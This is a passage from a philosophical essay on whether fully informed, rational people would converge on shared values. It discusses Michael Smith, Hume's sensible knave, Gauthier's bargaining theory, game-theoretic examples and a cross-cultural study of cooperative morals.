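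A cautious person could idealise herself in small steps. She gets some sleep, checks her facts and hears out a critic, and each improved version of her approves the next step. Most people would trust the early steps, which would correct many ordinary mistakes. But someone can take a different series of small steps, approve of every one, and arrive at different ends. This also makes agreement between people harder, because two people who would agree if they followed the same procedure may trust different procedures.

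### Smith's claim that rational agents converge

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that nobody has any reason to do anything unless all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. The problem in the title is that three plausible claims seem incompatible. Moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts. People who make them are motivated to act accordingly, unless they are irrational in some way. And beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, sets out Smith's solution, which runs roughly as follows:

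1. If it is right for people to do something in certain circumstances, they have a reason to do it.
2. What people have reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational.
3. All fully rational agents would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
4. So what is right does not depend on what anyone happens to want.

These are normative reasons, which justify an action, unlike motivating reasons, which explain why someone did it. Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams, who held that a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith added that correct deliberation makes a person's desires more coherent and unified.

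For Smith, as for Railton, the idealised self gives advice rather than setting an example. Smith imagines a squash player who has suffered a humiliating defeat and longs to hit the winner in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake hands. But his fully rational self, knowing the state he is actually in, would want him to leave the court.

Philosophers have attacked every part of this argument. In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) denies that people's reasons are what they would desire if they were fully rational. But most of the criticism concerns convergence, because Smith needed a very strong form of it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines that everyone who actually exists wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but if they had happened to want something else, the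 moral facts would have been different. He therefore required every possible rational being to converge. In Hubin's terms, all of an agent's admissible successors would have to contain the same shared desires, whatever set of desires the agent started with. Two idealised versions of the same doctor who disagreed about how a doctor in her position should live would be a counterexample.

The requirement of convergence seems absurd for tastes in beer and wine. Smith prefers beer, but he did not think that full rationality would make wine drinkers prefer it too. He counted a person's tastes among her circumstances, so everyone can agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar that serves good wine.

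Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, considers this a real advance, but points out that it still requires a lot of agreement. He uses Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. A man's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants to refrain from cruelty even if he later desires it. Fully rational agents would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share all the ideals.

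Many ideals are personal. Someone may want to always dress fashionably, even if he one day no longer cares about it, without thinking that shabby people are immoral or irrational. Full convergence would rule out ideals that one person holds and another may rationally lack. Kirwin suggests that it seems perfectly acceptable for people to differ in much of what they value, including in matters more serious than their taste in ice cream.

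Sobel explains that Smith means desires with the same content from each person's own point of view. The desires of Charles V and Francis I converged in this sense, since each wanted Milan for himself.

Strandberg also argues that even if all idealised selves agreed, they might give different advice to two people in the same situation, because they fit their advice to each person's actual desires. One could count those desires as part of the situation, but Strandberg finds this strained and doubts that it would save the idea that reasons are independent of what people actually want.

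### Whether reasons depend on convergence

Sobel rejects both of Smith's arguments that there can be no reasons without convergence. One is that if reasons were relative to each person's desires, people who disagreed about whether there was a reason to do something would be talking about different things. Sobel replies that they can still disagree about one person's reasons. On the relative view, whether Ann has a reason to emigrate depends on what she would want if she deliberated properly. Her friends can be right or wrong about that, just as they can be about how red wine affects the body.

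Smith also argues that the desires a person merely happens to have are arbitrary, and that arbitrary facts cannot justify anything. Sobel answers that his preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla gives him a reason to choose chocolate, even though he could be fully rational without it. Smith's view implies that if rational agents failed to converge, Sobel would have no reason to choose either flavour, or even to avoid pain, which he finds hard to take seriously, as most readers will.

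Sobel concedes that if reasons are relative to desires, there are probably no moral reasons that apply to all rational agents as such. People can therefore have reasons even if their informed desires don't converge, but they may not all have a reason to be moral.

### Whether convergence is likely

Smith's main evidence that rational agents would converge was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be discovered by reason alone. He added that people overlook how much they already agree, as shown by their shared use of words such as "brave" and "cruel", which evaluate what they describe. Moral argument had helped to end some disputes that once looked hopeless, and some of the remaining ones plainly came from poor reasoning. He expected desires to converge too, because a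 coherent person who changes her mind about what is desirable will come to want different things.

Sobel replies that people have often reached moral consensus through bad facts and bad logic. Persuasive speakers have won over listeners who could not object, or who shared the speaker's upbringing and vocabulary. None of this shows what good arguments would do among people who start with very different views. Sobel asks for a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree for the right reasons. Agreement among all living humans would not be enough either, because if it were, people could make themselves right by killing the dissenters.

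Smith also shared Derek Parfit's hope that ethics would progress now that belief in God no longer held back moral reasoning. Sobel notes that this undermines the historical evidence. If most past agreement rested on religious authority, it is weak evidence of what people would conclude without that authority.

Hubin doubts that deliberation would always lead people to the same ends, though he allows that it sometimes would. Two people who care about how their friends fare but not about strangers may look for a relevant difference between the two groups, find none, and come to care about everybody. But he sees no reason to expect convergence between someone who wants others to flourish for its own sake and someone who wants them to suffer and die for its own sake, even if both have all the facts and as much time as they like. Each can make his desires more systematic without moving towards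 the other.

Perhaps no human being is like the second person, or perhaps anyone who is has other desires that would lead him back. Humans would then converge because of a lucky fact about human nature, but Smith needed reason itself to produce the convergence. Idealisation might even increase disagreement. In Hubin's example, two people differ slightly over how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they learn more and reflect, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire.

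The appeal to luck refutes Smith's 1994 view but not Railton's, which relies on the ways people happen to be alike and was never meant to cover all possible minds. Hubin says he is very pessimistic about agreement among actual humans as well, but he does not argue for this at length, and an invented dispute about taxes is weak evidence. Thought experiments about possible beings cannot show how far actual people would agree.

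### The successful criminal and the coherent Caligula

Gilbert Harman's successful criminal is meant to be a fully rational person whose ends do not converge with those of other fully rational people. He observes no requirement against harming people outside his own organisation. According to *The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, this is not due to inattention, ignorance, bad reasoning or weakness of will. If such a person is possible, Smith's theory implies that there are no moral facts for anybody, because it requires all fully rational people to agree.

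Smith replied in 1994 that the criminal was intellectually arrogant, since he clings to his own view of his reasons although so many others reject it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* judges this reply inadequate, and its title suggests why. The criminal might listen to his critics, admit that he could be wrong about any matter of fact, and still not want what they want. Smith could insist that the criminal ought to be less sure about what fully rational agents would want. But other people's opinions on that question are evidence only if it has a single answer, and the criminal's existence puts that in doubt.

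Smith now agrees that the reply failed, and he explains why with two less sinister characters. Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on the philosophers Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon, are both excellent at moral reasoning. Each studies the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. Because both are careful and decent, their disagreement threatens the hope for shared standards more than any criminal does. We would need to know what is desirable to say which of them started from bad premises, but Smith's theory was supposed to derive that from what ideal reasoners want. He admits that he could not define arrogance without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

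Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. She discusses a more extreme figure, taken from Gibbard, called the "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the facts, and his desires fit together perfectly. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people.

Many readers think this example refutes Street's view. A philosopher who believes that reasons exist independently of anyone's desires can say that Caligula overlooks a very good reason to stop, but must then explain how he could recognise this reason when no amount of information or reflection would move him. Street also argues that the example is much stranger than it looks. The Roman emperor was human, and a human that cruel would almost certainly have other desires that conflicted with his cruelty. A perfectly coherent Caligula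 would be more like a visitor from another planet, so intuitions about human tyrants are a poor guide to him. Other people can still hate what he does and lock him up without first proving that he has made a mistake.

Railton can also grant that Caligula is coherent. On his account of interests and social rationality, torture might be good for Caligula and still be wrong. Caligula, like Hume's knave, could accept both claims and keep torturing people.

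### Smith's new argument from agency

In 2024 Smith described the route he took in *The Moral Problem* as a dead end. He still thinks people's basic desires are open to rational criticism, but he now bases that criticism on what it is to be an agent. An agent has desires, and beliefs about how to satisfy them, which together produce action. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, Smith says that some kinds of thing come with their own standard of goodness. A parasite feeds on a host at the host's expense, so a good parasite is one that does this well, regardless of what anyone thinks of parasites. He thinks agents are such a kind, and that ideal agents have the greatest capacity to do what they have reason to do. They must also be robust, meaning they would still do it if circumstances changed.

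He uses this as a test for theories of reasons. One theory is better than another if it explains as much with fewer assumptions, or if the ideal agents it describes act on their reasons more robustly. He applies the test to the Humean theory, which derives a person's reasons from her own desires once they are informed and coherent, and he adds a capacity for self-control. Even this agent may easily fail to act on her reasons. At twenty she may want a future that she will not want at forty, and she may ruin her later plans by pursuing it. Other people may also stop her. The Humean has to stipulate that her desires at different times harmonise, and that other people want compatible things, are too weak to stop her, or live where they cannot affect her.

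Smith therefore proposes that ideal agents want two more things for their own sake: that everyone have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and that they themselves not interfere with anyone's use of that capacity, unless that use would interfere with others. He also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If one of them temporarily lost the desire not to interfere, she would still know that she had a reason not to interfere, and self-control would make her act on it. On this view, every possible ideal agent has these two desires, so their convergence again does not depend on luck. Caligula and the successful criminal lack these desires and are defective agents, however coherent they are.

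Hubin warned in 1999 that one could easily guarantee convergence by building the right desires into the definition of rationality. Smith avoids this only if robustness is a fair test, which is open to doubt. An agent acts on her reasons more reliably when other people don't interfere with her, but it is less obvious that she does so when she doesn't interfere with them. An agent who accepts help from everyone and gives none might be as secure as an ideal one, at least while the others tolerate it. Smith excludes him by supposing that all ideal agents live together, so in effect the test compares whole communities. Smith also says he has shown only that his conception of an ideal agent is better than the Humean's, not that it is the best one.

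Even a correct account of ideal agency might not give Caligula a reason to care about meeting its standard. David Enoch raised this objection in 2006 against earlier theories that derived reasons from agency. Someone could agree that they fall short as an agent but ask why they should care, if they are content to be a "shmagent", something much like an agent but not subject to the standard. Smith holds that people cannot seriously doubt that they are agents, since even wondering whether they know anything is something they do. But he also counts great white sharks as agents, so being an agent in this basic sense does not commit anyone to helping others.

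Another objection, which Smith connects with a 2016 critique by Michael Bukoski, is that the conclusion is very vague. It holds that people have reasons to help, reasons not to interfere, and otherwise reasons to do whatever they want, but the argument hardly indicates how to weigh these against one another. This doesn't worry Smith, who thinks philosophers can make the reasons more precise by starting from these three instead of from the moral beliefs they feel surest of, and that people will have to settle much of the rest by agreeing on social rules.

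The new convergence is also much narrower. Smith now says he was wrong to demand that reasons outside morality be the same for everyone. Ideal agents might live very differently from one another, and the same agent might live differently at different ages. The ends they shared would concern how they treated one another. They would all want everyone to be able to pursue some life, but they might not agree on which lives were worth pursuing. And if one ideal agent gave more weight to helping and another to leaving people alone, they would still have to negotiate a rule, like the villages arguing over the gains from their wetland.

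## Conflicts of interest that knowledge does not remove

Even if idealisation works, so that everyone has definite informed interests and knows what they are, one person's gain may be another's loss. In that case, neither has made a mistake that more learning could correct. Such conflicts are easiest to see in other species, where few people would blame them on bad reasoning.

### Cuckoos, siblings and bees

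A tapeworm lives on what its host eats, so the two compete for food. Cuckoos similarly exploit other birds' parental care. A female common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the young cuckoo pushes the warblers' own eggs and chicks out of the nest, and the warblers feed it until it is much bigger than they are. Darwin discussed cuckoos in *Origin of Species*, alongside parasitic bees and slave-making ants.

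Warblers that feed a cuckoo chick mistake it for their own. If they recognised the egg, they could throw it out, as some hosts do, and their own brood would live while the cuckoo died. Knowledge would change which side lost, but the interests of the warblers and the cuckoo would remain just as opposed.

In 1974, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can put even parents and their young in conflict. Suppose a mother can keep feeding one young animal or save her strength for the next. Continuing would add 6 units to the young animal's reproductive success and take 8 from that of a future full sibling. The mother shares half her genes with each, so a unit counts the same for her whichever one gets it, and she does better to stop. But the young animal shares, on average, only half its genes with a full sibling. For it, the sibling's loss counts as 4 and its own gain as 6,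 so it does better if she continues.

The interests of mother and young conflict only when the sibling loses between 6 and 12. If it lost only 5, both would do better to continue, and if it lost 13, both would do better to stop. If the sibling has a different father, the two young share only a quarter of their genes on average, and the upper limit rises to 24. Neither mother nor young is mistaken, and the conflict would remain if both knew all the figures.

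Biologists have had trouble using this arithmetic to predict behaviour. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had produced few testable predictions, since it was unclear how a conflict between genes would appear in animals' behaviour. He had more hope for newer models, which predict how such a conflict ends as well as how large it could be.

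In Trivers's example, "does better" means "leaves more copies of its genes", which is not what makes something good for a person. Clear fluids would be good for Lonnie even if he never had children. A boy who loves his sister may lose more from her hunger than he gains from a second helping. The example therefore does not show that informed parents and children must have conflicting interests.

Even if Railton is right that evolution roughly matched people's wants to their needs, it could have matched each person's wants to their own needs without making different people's wants compatible. This weakens one reason for expecting harmony between people's interests.

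Darwin applied a similar thought to conscience in *The Descent of Man*. He believed that any social animal would acquire a conscience if it became about as intelligent as a human. It would be miserable when it remembered that a brief impulse, such as hunger, had overcome its more lasting social instincts. But what its conscience required would depend on its instincts. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

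The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution. His reply applies the hope for shared standards to bees. Darwin was not convinced, and pointed out that human societies had controlled their own numbers partly by killing baby girls. In a note of June 1873, he added the example of blood-revenge, which some peoples extended to a murderer's young children and regarded as a most sacred duty. He had no doubt that the custom was advantageous in violent societies.

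These examples are weak evidence against Sidgwick, because the people in them were far from fully informed, and a superior bee might be better informed than they were. They do show that human intelligence is not enough to make a creature's standards mild. The bees also show that agreement within a group may be worth little to some of its members. When the writer Frances Power Cobbe protested that Darwin's theory would reverse the principles of social duty, he answered that the bees' instincts served the good of the community. The workers could all agree on that, but it would be little comfort to the brothers they kill.

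### The knave and his critics

Unlike bees, people can discuss their rules and ask what each of them gains by following them. In the "Conclusion" of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argues that nearly every virtue, including temperance, good manners and generosity, makes life better for the person who has it. The one possible exception is justice. Society could not survive without respect for property, but it easily survives a single theft. Hume's "sensible knave" therefore "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

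Hume admits that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. If a man's heart does not rebel against it, he has lost a considerable motive to be honest, and Hume expects him to behave accordingly. An honest person has peace of mind and can look back on her conduct with satisfaction, but a man who sees nothing wrong with cheating will not miss that satisfaction.

Hume also observes that knaves who mean to cheat secretly and in moderation tend to give in to a tempting opportunity and permanently ruin their reputations. An ordinary knave's idealised self, knowing how weak his self-control is, might therefore advise him always to be honest. But this argument supports honesty only as a precaution against bad judgement, and the steadier and better informed a knave is, the more safely he can choose when to cheat.

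Hume adds that even a knave who is never caught is a dupe, because he has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws", while the best pleasures, such as conversation, study, health and the beauties of nature, cost next to nothing. This claim about the knave's informed interest may be true of many knaves. Someone who cheats to buy a third carriage has probably misjudged what would make him happy. But a knave can enjoy conversation and a fine view as well as anyone, and he may be stealing for something better than a carriage, such as medicine for his daughter. He would miss only the pleasure of reflecting on his own conduct, and only if he had a conscience.

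Railton holds that a knave's desires do not exempt him from moral duties, and that everyone else has reason to guard against him. He does not try to prove that the knave has a reason to be just. His view protects the moral standard, but it does not bring the knave's ends closer to his neighbours'.

### When everyone reasons like the knave

The knave prospers because other people are honest. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study what happens when nobody is honest. Suppose Clara and Otto agree to exchange goods by post. Each has to decide whether to send a parcel before knowing what the other has done. No court will enforce the agreement, and they will never deal with each other again. The numbers are the value of each outcome, first for Clara and then for Otto.

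| | Otto sends | Otto keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Clara sends | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Clara keeps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Clara does better by keeping her parcel, whatever Otto does. If he sends his, she gets 4 instead of 3. If he doesn't, she gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for Otto. If both act on this reasoning, each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had sent their parcels.

More information would not help, because both already know everything in the table. They need not be selfish either, since each could be buying supplies for a hospital. But the numbers have to include everything they care about. If Clara would feel wretched about cheating Otto, keeping her goods while he sends his is worth less than 4 to her, and she may not face a dilemma. Hume's honest person, whose heart rebels at cheating, is in this position.

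The philosopher David Gauthier thought that people could escape the dilemma without relying on such feelings. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people disposed to do the same. A "straightforward maximiser", who always does whatever benefits him most at the time, would keep the goods, so anyone who foresaw this would refuse to deal with him. On MacIntosh's account of the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, the cooperative disposition brings people the most utility they can practically attain in dealing with others who share it, and once they have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. If this is right, informed self-interest alone could bring people to shared terms.

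The obvious objection is that people would do even better by appearing trustworthy and then cheating. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls that when he raised this objection, he was told that people are too "translucent" to get away with it. Gauthier thought that people sometimes cannot hide their real intentions when they negotiate, so on balance they do better to be trustworthy than to pretend.

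Whether he is right depends on how translucent people are. Suppose half of all traders are trustworthy and half are cheats, with the same payoffs as Clara and Otto. Two trustworthy traders recognise each other and exchange goods with probability p, and a cheat fools a trustworthy trader with probability q. In all other cases both sides keep their goods and get 1. A trustworthy trader's expected payoff per encounter is then 1 + p − q/2, and a cheat's is 1 + 3q/2. Trustworthy traders do better only if p is more than twice q. If they recognise each other 80% of the time and cheats fool them 20% of the time, trustworthy traders average 1.7 and cheats 1.3. If cheats instead fool them half the time, cheats do better, averaging 1.75 against 1.55.

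The proportion of trustworthy traders also matters. p has to be only about 1.6 times q when nine traders in ten are trustworthy, but more than six times q when only one in ten is. The same person might therefore have an informed interest in becoming trustworthy in one town and in remaining a cheat in another.

If everybody knew everything, including one another's intentions, nobody could profit from secret cheating. But a knave's idealised self has to advise him about his actual neighbours, who are not fully informed, and more information would help the knave see which of them he could fool.

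### Whether it is rational to keep one's word

Parfit also attacks Gauthier's claim that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent, even when the act is bad for her. He imagines sharing a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by threatening to set off a bomb. To stay free, he makes himself someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other islander threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it would be rational for Parfit to refuse and die.

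Gauthier retreated to the weaker claim that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit answers that a disposition to ignore threats might have saved his life once, but that this would be a poor reason to die over a coconut now. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition still be worth having at the time of the act, but then he would lose his argument for keeping promises. People benefit from being trustworthy while they negotiate an agreement, but often stop benefiting when they have to carry it out. Someone who could break a promise quickly and in secret would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

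Informed people might still come to keep their agreements, even if Parfit is right about what is rational. He points out that on the ordinary theory of self-interest, too, people should become trustworthy if that is best for them. The theory implies only that some of the acts that result from being trustworthy are irrational. This disposition would be enough for people to converge on terms, provided they could not drop it whenever they liked.

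They would also need some way to acquire this disposition. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) describes the claim that rational agents would choose it as the part of Gauthier's programme that has met with the most scepticism, and notes that he did not specify a mechanism. Most people probably learn to keep their word as children, before they could work out whether doing so benefits them.

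Gauthier later stopped describing rational agents as maximisers and came to think that they take their reasons from what would be fair and efficient, provided others do so too. This makes agreement much easier to explain, but only because it builds some fairness into the definition of rationality, the shortcut that Hubin warned against.

### Too many stable arrangements

People mostly deal with others they expect to meet again. Suppose there is always some chance that Clara and Otto will make another exchange. Clara sends her parcel each time until Otto fails to send his, and then she stops for good. If Otto cheats, he gets 4 once and 1 from then on, whereas if he keeps sending, he gets 3 every time. Sending is better for him if the chance of another exchange is more than one in three. They can then cooperate without a court or any special disposition to keep promises.

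Unfortunately, repetition also makes many other arrangements stable. If neither ever sends anything, neither can gain by starting. Or suppose that, by custom, Clara sends a parcel every time and Otto only every other time. Clara averages 1.5 per exchange and Otto 3.5. She may resent this, but if she ever withholds a parcel, Otto will stop sending altogether and she will get only 1 per exchange from then on. As long as the chance of another exchange is always above about 77%, neither can gain by breaking the custom alone.

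Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Roughly, if people care enough about their future dealings, almost any pattern of behavior can be stable as long as it gives each person more than the least the others could force on them. Clara and Otto could both understand the theorem and still not know which pattern to follow. In real societies, the pattern people follow often depends on custom and on who was powerful when the custom began.

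A caste system can last even if most people would prefer to live without it and everyone knows this. A family that ignores the rules loses its neighbours' company and trade, and the neighbours keep their distance because they would be treated the same way if they didn't. No family would gain by acting first. To end the system, families would have to be confident that the others will act, as well as know what the others want.

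Railton thinks the dominant moral views are unlikely to reflect everyone's interests equally when people whose interests conflict greatly also differ greatly in power, as they usually do.

### Twelve units of grain

Power can affect the terms of an agreement even when nobody cheats. The two villages by the river have agreed to preserve their wetland and now have to divide the gain. Suppose the gain is 12 units of grain a year, each village values every unit equally, and neither gets any without an agreement.

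In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this kind. He listed conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating the parties alike if their positions are alike, and proved that only one outcome meets them all. That outcome is the division that gives the largest product when the two parties' gains, compared with having no agreement, are multiplied together. For the villages, this is 6 and 6, with a product of 36.

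Now suppose an engineer discovers that the upstream village could secure 4 units on its own by building a bank on its side of the wetland. Its gain from an agreement is then whatever it gets beyond those 4. If the villages kept the 6 and 6 split, their gains would be 2 and 6, and the product would be 12. If they split the grain 8 and 4, each would gain 4, and the product would be 16, the highest possible. In effect, the upstream village takes the 4 units it could have had anyway, and the two share the other 8 equally. The engineer is right and both villages believe him, but his discovery makes the division less equal.

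Economists call a division efficient if nobody could have more without somebody else having less. A split of 6 and 6 is efficient, but so are 8 and 4 and even 12 and 0, because any grain for the village with nothing would have to come from the other. Only divisions that leave some grain unused are inefficient. Informed villagers can agree to avoid these, but thirteen ways to divide the grain in whole units remain, and their knowledge gives them no reason to prefer one. In Nash's solution, the choice depends on how well each village could do without the other and how badly it wants what is on offer.

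The poorer village's need, which it had hoped would count in its favour, can count against it in this kind of bargain. In the earlier case, where neither village can secure anything alone, the poorer one might be desperate for the first few units and care less about the rest. If the value of its share is the square root of the number of units, the product is largest when the richer village gets 8 and the poorer one 4. The poorer village has more to fear from a breakdown in the talks, so it settles for less. An impartial judge who counted both villages' interests equally, as Railton's social rationality requires, would probably give it more than half.

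Gauthier recognised that bargains can reflect mere force, so he excluded any advantage that people had gained by making others worse off. If the upstream village could secure its 4 units only by flooding its neighbour's fields, those units would not count, and the villages would be back to 6 and 6. (Gauthier's formula differs from Nash's but gives the same results for these divisions.) He argued that people do not willingly comply with terms that rest on coercion. This is sometimes true, and unwilling partners can be expensive to supervise. But if the downstream village can have either 4 units or none, its people may keep the agreement reliably for years while thinking it a disgrace.

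### Goods that not everyone can have

A better harvest might make the villages' dispute less bitter. But some goods can't be provided for everyone, because they consist in having more, or ranking higher, than other people. People have called these positional goods since the economist Fred Hirsch wrote about them in 1976. All the runners in a race can get faster, but only one can come first. Everyone in a city can move to a bigger house, but only a tenth of them can live in the biggest tenth of houses. A second Milan could have allowed Charles V and Francis I to live in peace, but adding a second first prize to a race would make the first worth less.

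Hume saw a similar difficulty when he wrote that "one man's ambition is not another's ambition," because the same event will not satisfy both. He excluded ambition and avarice from the foundation of morals for this reason, not because he thought them weak. He relied instead on humanity, a concern for other people's welfare that he thought everyone shares to some degree. People appeal to this shared concern when they call a man vicious and expect everyone to agree, whereas calling him a rival describes their own situation. But Hume conceded that humanity may be weaker than ambition. If so, it may not stop two ambitious people from fighting over one throne, even though both feel it.

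Competition for rank can also make everybody worse off. Suppose employers prefer the applicants who have spent longest in school. Each applicant then has a reason to stay another year. If they all do, their ranking stays the same and each has spent an extra year in school. The applicants face the same kind of problem as Clara and Otto, and informed people might agree to limit such contests, as sports federations do when they ban drugs. Competitors would then waste less time and effort, but the number of winners would not increase.

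People often need a high position to get something else, and being better informed would not remove that need. Patients waiting for a kidney want to be near the front of the queue because they want to live, and they would want this just as much if they had no vanity. A hopeful naturalist could still say that people would care less about rank if they were better informed. Hume would have agreed, since he thought the pleasures of luxury feverish and empty, and many people who chase status probably do overestimate how much they will enjoy it.

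Wanting to be well thought of does not always set people against one another. Hume believed that the love of fame supports morality, because people who care about their reputation keep examining their own conduct. He noted that people are jealous of others' success in pursuing money and power but nearly always wish a generous person well. People in a town can think well of all its honest inhabitants at once. Societies can therefore reduce conflict by admiring qualities that many people can have, although anyone who wants a reputation for exceptional generosity still needs most people to be less generous.

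### Terms that vulnerable people can accept

Naturalists can accept all of these conflicts. Railton says that his own account "emphasizes conflict rather than equilibrium". Naturalists can reply that people who can hurt and help one another will still have good reason to accept certain terms, however different their ends.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a version of this reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961), starting from a few obvious facts. Human beings are easy to injure, and even the strongest has to sleep. They care about others only to a limited extent, they are prone to temptation, and the food, clothes and shelter they need are scarce. Given these facts, Hart argued, people need rules that restrict violence, protect some form of property and make promises binding, along with penalties for those who would otherwise take advantage. If humans had impenetrable shells, they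 might have little use for a rule against killing.

A ban on unprovoked violence is again the easiest of these to accept. Everyone also has an interest in some rule about who owns what, since nobody will sow a field if anyone may harvest it. But they can disagree about which rule, for the same reason that the villages disagree about the grain. People who expect to trade have an interest in agreements being kept and in some accepted way to settle disputes. They may also agree to help in emergencies that could happen to anyone, at least if helping is a small burden. Sailors, for example, can accept a duty to rescue the shipwrecked without knowing which of them will need it.

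Railton adds that such norms are more stable where people can influence others by following the norms themselves. When Clara sends her parcels, she gives Otto a reason to send his. But one taxpayer's honesty has almost no effect on that of a million others, so large societies also need penalties. Suppose a court takes 2 units from any trader who fails to send a parcel. Keeping the goods now brings Clara 2 if Otto sends his and −1 if he doesn't, compared with 3 and 0 for sending, so even a knave would send. Railton favours this sort of remedy. He thinks philosophers should stop trying to show that morality is rational whatever a person's ends are, and ask how people could change their way of life so that moral conduct would more often serve the ends they have.

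Relations between countries follow a similar pattern. Railton observes that international prohibitions on aggression are stronger and more widely accepted than international principles of equity or redistribution. Most countries can do one another some harm, so most benefit from rules against attack, but a poor country can rarely make a rich one share its wealth.

Agreement of this kind may also leave out people whom the others need not fear or please. Many ancient cities punished murder, theft and fraud among their citizens while those citizens owned slaves. Elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist or to make humans feel their resentment. He thinks people ought to treat such creatures gently but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice.

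The two villages are luckier, since each can damage the other's dykes. They could agree to leave the dykes and the wetland alone, to honour whatever division they settle on, and to let a third village hear complaints. These terms would be worth accepting whether the villages divided the grain 6 and 6 or 8 and 4.

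## What surveys and discussion experiments show about agreement

If people accept rules against violence and theft because they are easy to hurt and depend on one another, such rules should turn up almost everywhere. Anthropological records allow a rough test. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched these records for seven kinds of behaviour that game theorists regard as ways of cooperating: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. They predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven morally good.

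### Seven values in sixty societies

Curry and his co-authors studied records of 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, some by a trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and knew the language. The team collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the authors read every paragraph, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant.

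Of the 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one ethnographer admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk record approval of respecting property.

Respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies and helping family in 78%, but dividing disputed resources appeared in only 15%. The absences probably reflect thin records more than disagreement, since the team found more of the values in societies that ethnographers had written more about. The figure for property also fits Railton's expectation that people establish rules against theft early and widely.

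This is good evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit. It is much weaker evidence of shared standards, because the categories are broad enough to hide serious disagreements. Under reciprocity, the coders counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demands blood feuds and one that demands reconciliation would count as agreeing. Under fairness, they counted both equal shares and shares in proportion to effort, so two villages that disagreed over which to use could both have counted as valuing fairness. The paper also reports that societies differed considerably over who could own what, including whether people could own each other.

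Loyalty to one's group can divide people, just as the shared desire for Milan did. If two neighbouring peoples each believe that a good person fights for his own side, the coders record the same value for both, even though it leads them to fight each other.

People can also agree that several things are good but disagree about which matters most. Curry and colleagues could not measure from the records how strongly people held each value or what they did when two values conflicted. Their impression was that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family before the group and others doing the reverse. Some societies had an overwhelming duty of revenge, while others put the unity of the group first. They also found 18 passages in which two of the values clashed, half of them about family and group.

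These rankings matter because people rarely have to choose between loyalty and treachery. A young woman with a place at a distant college and a sick father at home, for example, has to choose between two things that everyone around her considers good. Seven values can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and the advice she gets depends on how her society ranks them. If informed people agreed only on the list of values, they would still often disagree about whether a life had gone well.

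In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom was unsure what would count against the theory. His doubt was reasonable, because the authors hold that people condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with some greater cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Most apparent counterexamples can be explained this way. Bloom also pointed out that people moralise much besides cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. We would expect more agreement on the seven behaviours than on other parts of morality, because nearly every society needs them to function.

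### Counting moral words

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) compiled lists of words and phrases associated with each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness. They then used a computer to count how often these occurred in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics covering 256 societies, including the original 60. The program detected signs of fairness in 47% of the societies and of each of the other six values in at least 74%.

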